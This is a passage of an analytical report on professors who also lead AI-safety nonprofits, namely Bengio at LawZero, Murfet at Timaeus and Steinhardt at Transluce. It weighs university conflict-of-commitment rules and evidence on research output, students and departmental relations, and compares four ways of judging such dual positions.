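The Hertz Foundation also lists him as a technical adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. That entry may be out of date, because his 2023 AI2050 profile describes his work for Open Philanthropy as past. If he still advises the grantmaker, those hours would count too. He would also have a conflict of interest if he advised it on a grant to Transluce or to one of Transluce's competitors for funding.

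### Yoshua Bengio

In 2023 Bengio decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and developing AI that benefits everyone, according to LawZero's biography of him. That decision led to the founding of LawZero in 2025. He remains a full professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal. At Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, he has moved from scientific director to scientific adviser.

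"Full professor" is a rank and does not mean that someone works full-time. Bengio's public titles are consistent with a normal teaching load, part-time work, leave or a secondment. In a secondment, he would stay on the university's payroll and LawZero would reimburse it for part of his salary.

Bengio's job at LawZero is easier to combine with a professorship than Steinhardt's job at Transluce. Bengio shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who is also executive director. LawZero also has vice-presidents for talent, legal affairs, operations and communications, and two senior directors for research and development. With that many managers, a scientific director could choose the main research problems and review results without running the organisation day to day.

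However, a manageable job description doesn't show how much time Bengio spends on LawZero. He joined its board in January 2026, and LawZero (2026) listed fundraising, computing strategy and international growth among the board's priorities for the year. A founder with his reputation may be hard to replace in meetings with donors, even if someone else writes the budget.

Besides his work with LawZero, Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks with more than 100 expert contributors, and is a member of the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, according to his website. Such work might count as public service rather than outside employment, but it still takes time, so a head of department who looked only at LawZero could underestimate how much of his time was already committed.

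#### The rules in Montréal

IVADO (2020), a Montreal consortium for AI research, summarised the main rules at the Université de Montréal and two affiliated schools in a guide to responsible conduct. Staff and students must follow their home institution's policies, and in joint projects they may also have to follow a partner institution's.

Bengio's home institution is the Université de Montréal. If a project also involved researchers from another university, that university's rules could apply too. LawZero's policies would bind him as an officer of the nonprofit, but its permission would not replace the university's.

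IVADO's guide also says that a conflict of interest "n'est pas une accusation" (is not an accusation). This applies to Bengio's overlapping roles at the university, Mila and LawZero. Listing them shows where the institutions may need safeguards, which may already exist.

Professors at the Université de Montréal also negotiate their working conditions through a union, the SGPUM. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT, 2024) reported that SGPUM members approved an agreement in principle in February 2024, with 78.4% in favour, at a meeting of more than 500 people. A collective agreement is a contract between the university and the union, so neither side can normally change its terms alone.

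CAUT's notice covers the vote but not the terms on outside activities. Judging Bengio's position requires those terms, the university's conflict rules and his appointment letter. California's 39-day limit does not apply in Montréal, and a figure for his weekly hours would be hard to interpret without the local limit.

Bengio also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds these chairs to support the research of professors linked to three national AI institutes, including Mila. The chair therefore connects him to Mila even though he is no longer its scientific director. If the chair's terms reserve part of his time for research at the university or Mila, his work for LawZero would have to fit around that commitment.

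#### LawZero's ties to Mila

LawZero began as a project incubated at Mila. Incubation usually includes some mix of office space, staff, computing and administrative help until a project can operate independently. LawZero's announcement does not include the terms of the arrangement.

Those terms would show whether Mila subsidised the new nonprofit and whether it got anything in return. They might also settle who owns code or results produced before the separation. For example, a researcher who started a project on Mila's payroll and finished it at LawZero would need to know which organisation could publish or license the work.

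Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive, was one of the six directors LawZero appointed in January 2026. She knows how to run a large AI institute, and she could help the two organisations avoid duplicating work. But she also has a duty to act in Mila's interests, which may differ from LawZero's.

If LawZero wanted to hire five of Mila's researchers, or both organisations asked the same donor for money to buy computing, Pisano would have reasons to favour each side. Bengio could face a similar problem as LawZero's scientific director and Mila's adviser. A common remedy is for Pisano and Bengio to declare the interest and leave the decision to the other directors, as Transluce's policy requires.

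The board was large enough for Bengio and Pisano to both withdraw from a decision about Mila. Four directors would remain: Maria Eitel, who chairs the board, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Yuval Noah Harari and John Rose. Bengio was the only LawZero executive among the six appointees. LawZero also hired a search firm, a consultancy and a law firm to help with its appointments and governance. It is not clear from the announcement how the directors handle particular decisions about Mila.

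None of this shows whether Bengio has a conflict of commitment. Pisano's seat on the board could help coordinate Bengio's work at Mila and LawZero, but neither organisation can decide how much time he owes his students at the Université de Montréal.

### Daniel Murfet

Murfet worked on algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and some mathematical physics at the University of Melbourne. His most recent subject there was statistical learning theory, which studies how systems learn from data. It led directly to his work with Timaeus, which uses a branch of the field called singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training.

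Murfet was involved with Timaeus by its launch in 2023, more than a year before he left Melbourne. The two versions of its launch announcement differ on whether he was already its research director. If he was, a rule like California's would have required him to get approval first. He might not have needed approval if he only developed the research agenda through university research and joint papers.

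Melbourne's rules on outside work, not California's, applied to Murfet during that period. To apply them, the university would have needed to know whether Timaeus paid him, how many hours he worked, and whether it considered the research part of his academic job. The launch announcement describes his role but doesn't include these details, and it gives no reason to think he lacked permission.

Murfet's university research closely matched Timaeus's agenda, so a seminar on singular learning theory at Melbourne could have served his students and the nonprofit equally well. Hiring staff for Timaeus would have been much easier to classify as outside work.

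In his MATS biography, Murfet gives no reason for leaving in early 2025 beyond the new job. He may have preferred to work on AI safety full-time whatever the university offered, so his departure is not evidence that Melbourne had refused him leave or that its limits were too strict.

*Dr Daniel MURFET*, an undated University of Melbourne staff profile, lists an office for him in the School of Mathematics and Statistics. It gives his research interests as logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories, and the newest publication it lists is from 2018. It mentions neither statistical learning theory nor Timaeus, so it is probably years old. His own account of leaving is much better evidence than the profile of whether he still works there.

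After Murfet resigned, Melbourne's limits no longer applied to his work at Timaeus. Any doctoral students he was supervising would have needed a new main supervisor or an arrangement for him to keep supervising them from outside the university.

### The three positions side by side

| | Steinhardt | Bengio | Murfet |
|---|---|---|---|
| University post | associate professor, UC Berkeley | full professor, Université de Montréal | mathematician at Melbourne until early 2025 |
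| Nonprofit role | chief executive of Transluce, whose first tax year began in May 2024 | co-president and scientific director of LawZero, founded in 2025; director since January 2026 | involved in Timaeus's 2023 launch; left Melbourne to direct its research |
| Local rules | APM-025 | university policies and the professors' collective agreement | Melbourne's rules on outside work, until he left |
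| What they would require | prior approval, a yearly report and at most 39 days, unless an exemption or exception applies | compliance with the university's rules, and possibly a partner's on joint projects | nothing for Timaeus after he left; before that, it depends on his role |
| Reported hours at the nonprofit | 40 a week in 2024 | no figure | no figure for his time at Melbourne |
| Still unclear | any leave, reduced appointment or approval | how he divides his time, and any leave or secondment | his hours, pay and any approval before 2025 |

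## Arguments and evidence about dual positions

In 2018, AI researchers publicly debated whether dual positions are a good idea, as Facebook was hiring professors who kept part of their university posts. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported that the company had hired at least a dozen researchers into these "dual affiliation" roles. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, spent 80% of his time at Facebook. Computer science professors Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that the arrangement harms students and holds back research and innovation.

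LeCun defended dual affiliation in an announcement by Facebook (2018). He wrote that professors could keep teaching and advising, much as many professors of medicine, law and business combine two jobs. Facebook would support doctoral students and give millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, so professors could spend less time raising money. According to GeekWire, he also told reporters that the company hired only one or two people from each university.

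The comparison with medicine is imperfect because professors of surgery often teach students in the hospitals where they operate, while doctoral students in AI learn little from a professor's work in an outside laboratory unless the laboratory lets them in.

Oren Etzioni, one of Facebook's critics, was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that let its researchers keep their university posts. He told GeekWire that he believed Facebook had first asked University of Washington professors for 80% of their time, which would have left none for their educational duties. He suggested to Axios that professors divide their time equally instead. He objected to the share of time, so the same objection would apply to a nonprofit that wanted four days a week.

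### The case against

The case against dual positions has four premises: a professor has limited attention, her students suffer when she spends it elsewhere, her loyalties are divided, and her university subsidises another organisation. The premises about attention and students apply almost as well to a nonprofit as to a company. The premises about loyalty and subsidy are weaker when the outside organisation has no shareholders and publishes its work.

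A professor's attention is limited, whether the outside employer is a company or a nonprofit. Professors might take the extra hours from their leisure rather than from the university, as those who license their inventions do in a model by Thursby and colleagues, which Toole and Czarnitzki (2007) discuss in *Life Scientist Mobility from Academe to Industry*. But the model leaves out professors who take jobs at companies. A professor can advise a licensee at weekends, but the director of a 20-person organisation also has to be available on weekdays.

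The evidence that dual positions harm students is anecdotal but specific. Morrisett and colleagues heard of students who complained quietly that they saw less of their adviser because they weren't working on problems related to the adviser's company. Other students chose such problems to get more time with the adviser. Some came to think less of academic research after watching their professors concentrate on industry. None of these effects requires a profit motive, so a student whose adviser works with an alignment nonprofit could just as easily drop a thesis on statistics for one on the nonprofit's current project.

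Divided loyalty takes a different form at a nonprofit than at a company. A company may press a professor to steer her own and her students' research towards its products and deadlines. A nonprofit may have no product, but it needs results to show its donors, and a professor who directs it probably believes in its mission more strongly than most consultants believe in a client's. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* explains that the difficulty remains even when no money is involved, because a conflict of commitment can arise between two legitimate professional obligations. Such a conflict is harder to avoid than one between duty and financial gain. For example, a professor on a hiring committee may sincerely think that the best candidate is the one whose work would help her nonprofit.

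Open publication helps, but it does not clearly distinguish nonprofits from companies. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who joined Facebook's laboratory in 2018, told Axios that researchers there set their own agendas and could publish results that reflected poorly on the company. A nonprofit that tests unreleased models may have to keep its results confidential. David Rabban, a scholar of academic freedom whom Euben quotes, thought that universities should restrict outside work that interferes with scholarship, since professors may struggle to separate unpublishable projects from their academic research. His argument applies to confidential model tests regardless of who commissions them.

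Suppose a professor earns $200,000 for the academic year and spends two of her five working days on a nonprofit. If she doesn't make up the time, the university is subsidizing the nonprofit by $80,000, half of it within the usual allowance of one day a week for outside work. A company's shareholders would keep part of the gain from such a subsidy, but anyone can use the methods a nonprofit publishes, so a university with a public mission may consider the money well spent. In *A Framework for Assessing the Permissibility of Academic Leaders' Outside Activities*, McCoy, Gaines and colleagues (2025) accept benefits to society as a possible justification for an outside role, even if the university gains little.

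Yet outside work that benefits society can still leave a department short of teachers. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington told Axios that companies' recruitment of professors was a "tragedy of the commons", because every employer depends on researchers whom only professors can train. Nonprofits also depend on these researchers.

### The case for

Supporters of dual positions can argue that a nonprofit is better placed than a university department to build and maintain software. A department typically employs few professional programmers, and its doctoral students need to write theses, so a tool that works for one paper may never become software that other people can rely on. A nonprofit can hire ten engineers to maintain such a tool. It can also start a project as soon as a donor agrees, without waiting for a student to join or a grant panel to meet.

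The strongest objection is that none of this requires the professor to run the nonprofit. She could advise it for a few hours a month while someone else manages the engineers, or the university could hire engineers itself. Whether these alternatives would work depends on how closely she needs to be involved. If the research direction changes every few weeks and only she can judge the results, monthly advice won't be enough. But if only one person can direct the research, the nonprofit is fragile and has good reason to train a successor.

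Independence from AI companies is a more distinctive advantage. Alignment researchers often study the products of companies that could otherwise fund them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more, but are also more insular and rely more on recent work. A nonprofit with charitable funding can choose questions that would embarrass a developer. But it may still depend on that developer for access to its models, and two or three large donors can influence an agenda as much as a company can. A university research group with public grants might be more independent than one funded by donors or companies.

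Tenure gives a professor some protection when her findings are unwelcome, and courts have sometimes protected outside work too. Euben describes two part-time professors at the University of Mississippi who worked for a legal services group that was suing the state over segregated schools. The university tried to stop them. In 1969 a federal appeals court found that the work had not hampered their teaching and that the university had treated them differently because their clients were unpopular. In 1998 the same court rejected Texas rules that kept professors from testifying against the state. That case was brought after a marketing professor agreed to be an expert witness for tobacco companies.

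These cases protect the professor in her university job. They don't stop the nonprofit's board from dismissing her, and they don't protect its 20 employees, who have no tenure. The protection is less useful to a professor whose summer salary and students' computing both come from the nonprofit, because she has much more to lose by criticising its donors.

A nonprofit also offers students internships, experienced colleagues and possibly a job, which matters in a young field with few professors to learn from. But working with one can also narrow their choices. Morrisett and colleagues warned that a student's degree may come to depend on a continuing relationship with the outside organisation, since the university can't supply the same resources. A student who falls out with the nonprofit's engineers in her fourth year could lose the computing her thesis needs, and her adviser, as the nonprofit's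 director, would be on the other side of the dispute.

Finally, supporters say that universities which forbid dual positions will lose people altogether, which is a real risk in AI. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model of moves to industry, based on data from nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave for industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. McCoy and colleagues do not find the retention argument persuasive, at least for deans and hospital executives. If an outside role has no other justification, they consider the demand for it self-serving and suggest that the university raise pay for the main job instead. Higher pay would do less for an alignment professor, who may want engineers and computing more than a larger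 salary.

### Evidence on research output

Boyer and Lewis concluded in 1984, in work that Euben quotes, that professors who consult are at least as active in their campus roles as those who don't. This may be because energetic professors are more likely to do both. The finding also may not apply to professors who direct nonprofits, since few consultants at the time did as much outside work as a director does. In a 1975 survey that Euben also cites, 19% of academics consulted for at least half a day a week and only 6% for more than a day. Euben found very little research on how outside work affects teaching or learning.

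Toole and Czarnitzki studied much heavier commitments. They started with about 61,000 life scientists who had led research funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1972 and 1996, and picked out those who joined companies through a federal programme for small businesses. The programme required these scientists to spend at least 51% of their time at the company during the project. Toole and Czarnitzki compared them with randomly selected peers.

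The scientists who joined companies had produced more publications, grants and patents than their peers, but their academic output fell significantly afterwards. Toole and Czarnitzki estimated that each move led to 25.9% fewer journal publications and 206.2% fewer patents a year. Because a scientist's own patenting can't fall by more than 100%, the second figure only makes sense relative to the replacement's output. It implies that the departing scientist patented about three times as much as the replacement.

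Both estimates assume that the scientist leaves for good and that the university immediately hires a typical peer. Neither assumption fits a dual position. A professor who stays part-time still publishes at the university, which reduces the loss, but the university can't fill her post to make up the rest. The 25.9% is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from a professor's work at an alignment nonprofit.

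A later paper by the same researchers comes closer to the case of dual positions. According to a summary by ZEW, the German institute that published it, scientists who left only partly, or who later returned, published as much as the control group, but none of the groups got back to its own earlier level. So a professor can publish as much as her colleagues but less than she used to, and a department that compares her only with them won't notice the decline.

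The effect also seems to vary by field. Toole and Czarnitzki describe a study by Lowe and Gonzalez-Brambila of 150 professors who started companies, drawn from 12 universities. The engineers published more than both their former classmates and their co-authors at the same institution. The biomedical researchers published more than their classmates but less than their co-authors. AI research is probably closer to engineering, since researchers can often write papers about what they produce in an outside job.

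In *Attention to Exploration*, Fini, Perkmann and Ross (2022) studied scientists at one large research university. They found that founding a company led professors to work on topics that were new to them, and that their research then had more impact. If these benefits come from contact with practical problems, working with a nonprofit could bring them too. They are less likely for an alignment professor whose nonprofit works on the same questions she was already studying.

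### Evidence from AI researchers with two affiliations

In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied 3,965 AI researchers with both university and company affiliations, a position much more like Steinhardt's or Bengio's. They had written 77,847 papers. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for those without it. Most of that gap arose because companies attract stronger researchers. To remove this effect, Yue compared papers that the same person wrote with a university team and with a company team. Company involvement then raised citations, adjusted for field, by 12% to 44%, depending on the statistical model.

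Yue explains the result as a trade-off. A company supplies data, computing power and engineers, which improve a paper, but it also steers researchers towards its preferred topics, which may make the paper less useful to science. Two of his findings support this. The gain was larger at companies with more resources, measured by how many other papers they published that year. Researchers also moved towards subjects such as natural language processing and away from interdisciplinary problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics.

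A 20-person nonprofit has far fewer resources than Google, so under the same trade-off the benefit should be smaller. The constraints should also be looser, at least for a professor who chose the nonprofit's agenda herself. It is unclear which difference matters more, but it probably depends on how much computing her research needs.

Yue's comparison shows that a researcher's company papers do better than her university papers, but not whether the second job made her university papers fewer or worse. If she gave her best ideas to the company, the comparison would look favourable to dual positions even while her university group declined.

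Citations are an imperfect measure. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025) reviews evidence that papers by authors with several affiliations tend to be cited more. It also warns that rankings give universities a reason to offer affiliations to people whose main job is elsewhere. A paper can add to two institutions' totals even if neither has gained any research.

Leaving the university entirely seems to have a different effect. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* used OpenAlex, a large publication database, and found that the work of AI researchers who moved to industry tended to become less novel and have less impact. This may be partly because some of them stopped publishing their best work. Even so, the contrast with Yue's findings gives universities some reason to let professors work part-time rather than lose them entirely.

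Very little of this evidence concerns students. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied the departures of AI professors from universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raise less money. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. This supports the worry about losing teachers, but the study covers professors who left their universities rather than those who are away two days a week, and the number of start-ups is a poor measure of whether a doctoral student got useful comments on her thesis.

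Existing methods for studying conflicts of interest could easily miss professors' ties to alignment nonprofits. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) sorted authors' affiliations into industry and non-industry, and counted both nonprofits and universities as non-industry. A professor who listed both Berkeley and Transluce would correctly be counted as having no tie to industry, but the method would not detect her second job.

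### Colleagues with rival affiliations

Dual positions may also affect relations within a department. Grohsjean, Piezunka and Mickeler (2024), in *When colleagues compete outside the firm*, tested this on professional footballers. The 2018 World Cup made some club-mates opponents because they played for different countries. Using data from 3,652 league matches in the seasons before and after the tournament, the researchers compared club-mates who had faced each other there (142 pairs, counting each direction of passing separately) with pairs who had played in the tournament for teams that didn't meet.

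Grohsjean and colleagues found that club teammates whose national teams had played each other passed to each other less in the following season. The design is strong because players have little control over which countries they face, whereas professors choose their outside roles. However, a sports club is very different from a university. The researchers expect the effect only if people identify strongly with the outside organisation and the competition is intense.

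Two professors in one department might direct alignment nonprofits that apply to the same donor, who will fund only one. They might then become slower to share data or sit on each other's students' committees. A department chair who reviews each role separately would not see the rivalry. There is little reason to expect such a rivalry if the nonprofits work on different problems and have different funders.

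### Four standards and one professor

The proposed ways of judging dual positions lead to different conclusions in practice. For example, a hypothetical professor of computer science has tenure and a nine-month appointment. She directs a 20-person alignment nonprofit for 16 hours a week in term and full-time in the summer, when she takes no university pay. Her lectures are good and she publishes more than most of her colleagues, but two of her five doctoral students have waited six weeks for comments on their drafts.

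#### Samsa's criteria

Samsa proposes that a university should be concerned when the time or pay involved in a professor's outside relationships might induce "a dual loyalty" or otherwise cast doubt on her ability to meet her primary responsibilities. Under this proposal, the university would consider the relationships individually and together. It would classify the effect of a single relationship on a single action as a conflict of interest, and the net effect of all the relationships on her university work as a conflict of commitment.

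The professor meets this test for concern, since two days a week is a large commitment and 20 people depend on her for their jobs. A seat on another nonprofit's board would also count, even if it seemed harmless by itself. Pay is only one consideration, so she couldn't avoid scrutiny by giving up her salary.

The criteria are more useful for deciding when to review an outside role than for deciding whether to allow it. Almost any serious role might induce dual loyalty, and Samsa's abstract gives no threshold for when concern should lead to refusal. The chair would still have to decide whether the professor is doing her university job, and the late comments would be better evidence of that than the size of her outside role.

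#### Caps on hours

Under a cap of one day a week, a professor who spends 16 hours a week on a nonprofit is clearly over the limit. Over a 39-week academic year she spends 624 hours on it, or 78 eight-hour days, which is twice the University of California's limit. She would comply if she cut her outside work to eight hours a week, even if her students waited just as long for her comments.

Critics have long thought that counting hours is a poor fit for professors' work. In 1965 the American Association of University Professors and the American Council on Education wrote that precise time accounting was "incompatible with the inherent character" of academic work because the parts of that work are so closely connected. A 1985 Texas report, which Euben also quotes, argued that time should not be emphasized unless there is gross neglect or abuse.

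Critics of a cap on days of outside work tend to overlook that it lets a department chair object before anyone is harmed, without having to prove that a respected colleague is neglecting her students. It also gives the professor a reason to refuse when her nonprofit asks for another day.

#### Review by results

Boise State University encourages those who review outside work to check whether a professor is meeting performance standards, because much academic work happens off campus and outside office hours. It also asks whether the professor has arranged cover for her duties and whether outside work takes more than 20% of her time.

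The hypothetical professor would do well in a review of her publications and teaching scores, but less well if the chair asked her students how long they wait for comments. The result also depends on whom she is compared with, since the later study by Czarnitzki and Toole suggests that someone like her could match her peers while falling below her own earlier record. A university that requires only adequate work should not penalise her for the decline, but it should know that it is getting less from her than before.

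The main drawback is delay, because a neglected doctoral student may not miss a deadline for three years, whereas a bad lecture course shows up within a term. Students also have good reasons not to complain about someone who will write their references. A review would work better if it used facts that don't depend on complaints, such as the dates of supervision meetings and how long students take to reach each stage of the degree. Someone other than the professor should collect this information.

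#### A formal joint appointment

Under a joint appointment, she could move to a 60% university post, with the nonprofit paying for the other two days a week. Her 78 days would then fall within time the university doesn't pay for. The department could use the savings to cover her teaching, and the subsidy would largely disappear. Morrisett and colleagues recommend that such agreements state the professor's duties to each employer. For long leaves, they also want a timeline and plans for mentoring, teaching, service and conflicts of interest.

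This standard is the fairest to her, but it is expensive for the nonprofit. With the $200,000 salary used above, the nonprofit would have to pay $80,000 a year plus benefits. The agreement would also need to specify what happens if the nonprofit runs out of money, since she may expect to return full-time and the department may have used her salary to hire someone else. Both part-time jobs could also grow until each employer expects four days a week, which is more than the contract requires.

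A joint appointment doesn't resolve a professor's divided loyalties. She would still decide whether the university or the nonprofit gets a promising idea. Her students might still feel that working on the nonprofit's projects is the way to get her attention, so they would need a second adviser with no role at the nonprofit.

#### Asking whether a smaller role would do

McCoy and colleagues propose a sequence of questions that could improve any of these standards. They wrote it for academic leaders such as deans, whose decisions affect a whole institution, so it would need some changes to suit professors. Reviewers would first ask whether the outside body's interests are closely related to the university's. If so, they would ask whether the role is likely to bring substantial benefits to the university or society, what risks it creates, and whether the university can manage those risks at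 a reasonable cost. They would also ask whether a smaller role would bring the same benefits.

That last question is the most useful one for the invented professor. Hiring an executive director might cut her term-time work to a day a week, and the nonprofit would keep her scientific judgement. If the nonprofit can't afford a director, or if donors would leave without her in charge, the joint appointment is the better choice. In both cases the chair should ask for a written account of the expected benefits at the start, then review it every year and check how quickly she returns her students' drafts.
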